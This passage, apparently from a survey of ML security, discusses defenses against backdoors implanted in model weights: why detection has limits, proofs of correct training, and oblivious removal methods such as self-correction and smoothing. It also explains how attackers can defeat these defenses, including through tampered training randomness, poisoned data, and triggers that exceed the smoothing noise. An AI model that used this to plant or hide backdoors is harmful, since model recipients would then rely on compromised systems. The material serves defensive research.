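Hong and colleagues had already argued in their work on handcrafted backdoors that no defense could stop every backdoor. They compare the recipient of a model to a customer who orders a program and receives only the compiled machine code. Security tools can recognize known malicious code and remove code that never runs, but no automatic tool can find every new backdoor in a program. Because a neural network can compute almost any function, they expect the same limit to apply to models.

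Hong and colleagues contrast weight implants with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a clean model err. Researchers have developed defenses with proven guarantees against some adversarial examples, partly because the attacker can change only a limited number of pixels by a limited amount. Someone who writes a model's weights can change millions or billions of numbers by any amount. Hong and colleagues also note that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

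The comparison is a good reason not to expect a universal detector, but it doesn't show that any particular implant is hard to find. A problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in most cases. Sparse PCA gives a stronger basis for a guarantee because researchers believe that even randomly generated instances are hard. Hong and colleagues think that for any given backdoored network, some defense can detect the backdoor, but the recipient doesn't know which one.

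### Proving that the training was correct

Hong and colleagues propose that customers require proof that the supplier trained the model exactly as specified, instead of inspecting an arbitrary model. They suggest using zk-SNARKs, short cryptographic proofs that a computation followed its stated steps, which anyone can check without seeing the private inputs. Unlike a supplier's signature, such a proof would rule out editing the weights after training.

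The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because a trainer can plant the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues by tampering with those numbers alone. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove that it generated them properly, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one is honest. The customer must also know that the data are clean, because a trainer who follows the training procedure correctly on poisoned data can give a valid proof for a backdoored model.

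Producing such a proof takes much more work than training the model. In 2022, Hong and colleagues considered efficient proofs infeasible, partly because rounding in fast hardware makes training hard to repeat exactly. Rounding still caused mismatches in 2026 when Liu and Tsai quantized a finished model, and training has many more steps where results can differ.

Proofs of training suit a customer who chooses the data and the training program and only rents computing power. They help much less when the customer pays for expertise and lets the supplier decide how to train. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

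### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without detecting it first, but doesn't guarantee success. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for methods that provably work. They compare the idea to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers up to 99, starting again from 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30 without requesting that sum directly, the user picks a random number, say 47. The program adds 47 to 20 and gets 67, subtracts 47 from 30 and gets 83, then adds 67 and 83 and gets 50. If the program gives the wrong answer for 20 + 30, this calculation avoids that error because it never uses that sum.

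All three steps are correct with a probability of about 0.85³, or 61%. The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost always right. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one chosen input would gain nothing, because the program never receives that input.

For a machine-learning model, the defender similarly works out the answer to one input from the model's answers to other, random inputs. The defender only needs to query the model, so it doesn't matter how well the attacker has hidden the backdoor in the weights. But the correct answers must follow a pattern that connects different inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the approach works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. They also prove that no method of this kind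 can work for every task.

Recognizing objects in photos isn't on that list, and nobody can calculate the right label for one photo from the labels of random others. The method must also take fewer resources than training a new model, or the recipient could train one instead. The 2024 paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems. In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues still described the approach as theoretical and recommended it as a priority for future research.

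A simpler method, called smoothing, is already practical for images. The defender runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that two inputs will then get similar answers if the difference between them is small compared with the noise, so a trigger that changes the input only slightly can't change the answer much. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a trigger that exceeds it.

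Smoothing also doesn't ensure that the answer is right. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* points out that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for a chosen input and everything close to it. The noisy copies of that input then all get the same wrong answer, so averaging their answers gives the wrong result too.
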